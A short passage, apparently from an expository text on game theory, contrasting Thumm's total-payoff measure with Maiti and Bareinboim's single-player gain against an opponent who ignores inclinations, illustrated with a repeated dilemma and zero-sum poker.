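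Thumm measures the players' total payoff when everyone responds optimally, while Maiti and Bareinboim's experiments measure how much one player gains against an opponent who ignores inclinations. In the repeated dilemma, Bob gains by following his inclination against tit-for-tat if he judges well, but Ann loses more than he gains, so the total falls from −2.0 to about −3.6. In poker, one player's winnings are the other's losses, so the total could not have improved however informative the inclinations were.
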